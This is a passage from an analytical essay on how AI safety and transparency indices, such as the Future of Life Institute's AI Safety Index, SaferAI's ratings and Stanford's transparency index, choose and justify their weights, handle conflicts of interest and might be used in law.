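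Companies can fairly demand correct facts and the same rules for everyone, but not weights that suit them, particularly since their own daily decisions affect millions of people who never agreed to them. Readers have a stronger claim to an explanation of the weights, because a bad weighting may lead them to trust the wrong company. People who bear the risks but never see the index, like the law students who missed out on scholarships, also have a stronger claim.

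Disagreement about values matters only where the weights affect the ranking. The Future of Life Institute doesn't have to defend equal weights to rank OpenAI above Meta, because no set of domain weights would reverse that order. It still has to defend its grades and its choice of domains. Ranking Meta above Z.ai does require a reason for equal weights, because a much heavier weight on current harms would put Z.ai ahead.

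With these corrections, the argument supports a more modest duty. Publishers owe readers reasons for their weights that people with other values can examine, and they owe fuller explanations as their rankings gain influence. They don't need everyone's consent, because no publisher could get it for any set of weights.

### The right to publish an opinion

A publisher can argue that it is a private body with a right to its opinion. Nobody expects a film critic to consult the public on how to weigh acting against photography. Readers who dislike one critic can read another, and several competing indices are probably better than a single official one.

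This reply works well for a blogger, and fairly well for today's AI safety indices, but it assumes readers can easily compare rankings. Kelley and Simmons point out that people can scan a column of numbers in seconds, while reading the reports behind it could take weeks. The 2026 AI Safety Index runs to more than 110 pages. Most people who hear about it will learn that Anthropic came first with a C+, but nothing about the weights.

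The alternatives also overlap. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators, AI Lab Watch's record of safety research and several of Stanford's benchmarks. Artificial Analysis includes a version of Scale's FORTRESS benchmark in its index. Scale and Gray Swan, which publish their own rankings or test results, both supported the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis launched alongside the index. Sharing good tests is not improper, but a reader who consults a second index may see some of the same judgements again and mistake them for independent confirmation.

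Publishers can argue that they are as free as any critic to choose their own weights, but they weaken this argument when they present their rankings as more than opinion. In a summary of its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute described its index as "an impartial evaluation". A publisher that asks for the trust people give to impartial bodies can't defend its weights as a critic's choice.

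The reply fails completely once someone other than the publisher makes a ranking binding. Kelley and Simmons mention the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that selects countries using 17 indicators from outside bodies, including the campaigning organisation Freedom House. The agency helps only countries that score above the median. Freedom House is entitled to publish its opinion of a government, but a country that loses aid because of that opinion can't choose to consult a different one. The government that adopted the ranking then has the main duty to justify the weights, and the publisher shares that duty if it lobbied for the adoption.

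### Who makes the AI indices

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Kulp reports that Tegmark wants to require companies to prove their models safe before selling them, and that the institute recruited public figures to sign the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey.

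Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a few employees signed but no corporate leaders did, and the institute found no signatories at the other five companies. If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, the endorsement would make up 1.7% of the index. A difference of about 0.6 grade points on this indicator would then account for Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud. On the same assumption, the endorsement and the survey together could move a company's overall score by at most 0.14 points, which is too little to explain the order of any other neighbours in the ranking.

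The institute reasons that a company that endorses the statement makes a public commitment to restraint. But someone who believes a ban would hand the lead to less careful developers would see the endorsement as a mistake. A reader who rejects the publisher's politics can still accept its grade for outside testing, but not a grade that depends partly on sharing those politics.

The institute has real safeguards. It chose outside reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes the evidence they saw and the companies' survey responses in full. It also explained Chinese regulation to the reviewers so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American and European disclosure habits. Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but the F it gave his company xAI doesn't suggest favouritism.

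The institute still chooses the indicators and gathers the evidence, so the panel can grade only what the institute gives it. Axios also points out that several reviewers share the institute's deep concern about advanced AI. A conflict-of-interest rule can keep out people with ties to the companies, but it doesn't ensure that the panel will disagree with the institute.

Artificial Analysis is closer to the industry. Besides Nvidia and Microsoft, it lists 24 supporters of its risk taxonomy, including the model developers AI21 and Naver but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The firm names all its partners, so readers can judge whether the companies' interests affected the selection of harms. They may well have had no effect on these harms, since almost anyone would include child abuse and biological weapons. The companies' involvement will matter more when the index expands to subjects such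 as privacy and manipulation, where protecting users may be expensive for developers.

SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, and then scored it. G42 came third of twelve with 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in two footnotes. Even without favouritism, a framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to score well, because SaferAI knows what earns points under its own criteria.

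G42's place also depends on a weight that SaferAI chose. G42 scores 38% for risk governance and Meta 15%, but Meta scores higher on both identifying and analysing risks. Meta would move ahead of G42 if governance counted for less than about 14% instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally.

Stelling and colleagues publish a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone can check whether they were generous to G42. At least two researchers reviewed each initial score, but every reviewer was one of the paper's authors. Having an outsider score this one company would have been a simple precaution.

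Stanford's team handled a similar problem more carefully. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues explain on the first page of their paper that they had finalized all the scores before then, that Klyman took no further part, and that another team member reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### Complaints about the indices

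Companies have said little in public about their grades. After the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind and xAI gave responses that did not address the weights. Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it would keep improving safety as its models advanced, and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies".

Mistral made a more substantial complaint after coming last in 2026. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mistral's customers decide how to deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. The company also argued that a few firms deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

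The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model. That is very hard for a company that publishes its models. But Mistral got an F in five of the six domains, and it could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both rank higher.

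Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without any added safety filters, because a determined attacker would run an open model that way. This choice is right for a government worried about attackers. It is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own filters, and the bank might reasonably want a different ranking.

The most detailed criticism from researchers concerns the first edition of Stanford's transparency index. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), by Nathan Lambert and colleagues on the blog of the open-research group EleutherAI, argued that the choice of questions acted as a hidden set of weights. The index counted some parts of the research process once and others six or seven times, and sometimes split different degrees of one disclosure into separate questions.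 Access to a model and to its training data, which the critics considered the most basic kinds of openness, earned only 3 points out of 100.

The critics also objected to questions that made sense only for a commercial service. The open research model BLOOM-Z lost points for not reporting how many people it affected, which its makers had no way to know. Lambert and colleagues recalculated its score as 85%. They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, which gives readers a reason to check that figure but doesn't weaken the argument about hidden weights.

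Stanford's researchers replied that releasing a model earned points on six indicators, not just one. The critics answered that OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of those six. The exchange was useful because both sides could point to published scores for individual indicators. Nobody could have the same argument about the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers don't score indicators individually.

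### A scorecard, a buyer's guide or a law

How much a publisher has to justify depends on what people use the ranking for.

| Use | Who relies on it | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign scorecard | Supporters and journalists | Correct facts and an open statement of what the publisher wants |
| Buyer's guide | People choosing a model | Independence from sellers and weights that buyers can change |
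| Investor's screen | Shareholders and insurers | Evidence that low scores predict losses, and a stable method |
| Legal requirement | Everyone the law binds | Fixed standards from an accountable body, and a right of appeal |

The Future of Life Institute says its index aims at "creating reputational pressure" on companies, which makes it at least partly a campaign scorecard. Environmental groups publish similar scorecards that grade politicians on their votes for bills the groups support, and few people consider this dishonest. An indicator for endorsing the superintelligence statement is acceptable in such a scorecard. It would be out of place in a buyer's guide, which is what Artificial Analysis says it wants to provide, because signing the statement doesn't show whether a company's model will leak a customer's data.

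Stelling and colleagues hope that regulators, investors, campaigners and companies that deploy AI will all use their assessment. All four groups can use its individual scores, but its weights can't suit them all equally well. An investor may care mostly about who can halt a risky release, while a company that deploys a model may care more about its safeguards.

A ranking needs the most legitimacy when it is used as a legal requirement, but recent AI laws and bills rely on disclosures, incidents and audits instead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines critical safety incidents by events such as unauthorised access. *Congress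 moves at tech pace* reports that the bill would also have a government watchdog check each year whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the auditors would need a government licence, and industry critics worry about their trade secrets.

None of these provisions depends on a company's rank in an index. This is an advantage because a rule like the American aid agency's would exclude about half of the companies however safe they all became, and a company could lose a government contract because a competitor had improved. For example, if a government bought only from companies above the median of the AI Safety Index, Z.ai, ranked fifth of nine, would be excluded even if its score doubled, as long as the four companies above it improved as much.

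OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would include comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such requirements depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't specify. If officials had to compare reports without an agreed method, an existing index could become the method by default, and its weights would gain legal force without a vote by any legislature.

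Indices are more likely to affect laws through their lists of indicators than through their rankings. Wan and colleagues say that the first transparency index contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. An index can show legislators what that practice is. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. A legislator who wanted to require practices that are already feasible could start from those commitments and ignore the ranking.

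### What publishers could do

Publishing the weights and the underlying scores is most useful to readers who disagree with the weights. It is less useful to people who object to the choice of indicators, and it doesn't help those who see only a headline. Publishers could also give a one-sentence reason for each weight, so that others can dispute it. For example, they could write, "We give existential safety the same weight as the other categories because our reviewers could not agree on its importance."

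A right of reply helps correct errors. In 2023 Stanford's team sent companies their scores and let them object before publication. This process favours companies with staff to spare. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and EleutherAI's critics feared that large firms could win simply by hiring people to write documents. Replies may also turn into private bargaining. The critics suggested publishing how each score changed and why, which would let readers tell a corrected fact from a concession. Publishers should accept corrections of fact and disclose them, but they shouldn't let companies negotiate the weights.

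Publishers should disclose their interests next to the scores those interests might affect. A reader who looks up G42's 24% should see there, not in a footnote, that SaferAI helped with the framework. A publisher that also campaigns could mark the indicators that reflect its campaigns and show the ranking without them. Doing this for the AI Safety Index would probably leave the ranking unchanged, except perhaps for the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the institute would gain credibility while giving up very little.

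A mixed panel is harder to arrange. The Future of Life Institute could add specialists in privacy or child safety, people who build open models, and researchers who doubt that AI threatens human survival. If it chose them all itself, critics would say it had picked weak opponents, so other organisations should nominate some members. The institute would then have to publish where the groups differ, since an average would hide the disagreement the new members were added to represent.

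Finally, a publisher can print several rankings for readers with different values, for example one that gives half the weight to current harms and one that gives half to existential safety. This takes less effort from readers than setting their own weights. Companies will advertise whichever ranking makes them look best, so the publisher should choose the sets of weights before grading and always show the rankings together. Journalists will still want a single headline. For the 2026 AI Safety Index, the institute could have written that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of the other six companies, which is true under any weights on its six domains. It could have left the closer comparisons to the tables.
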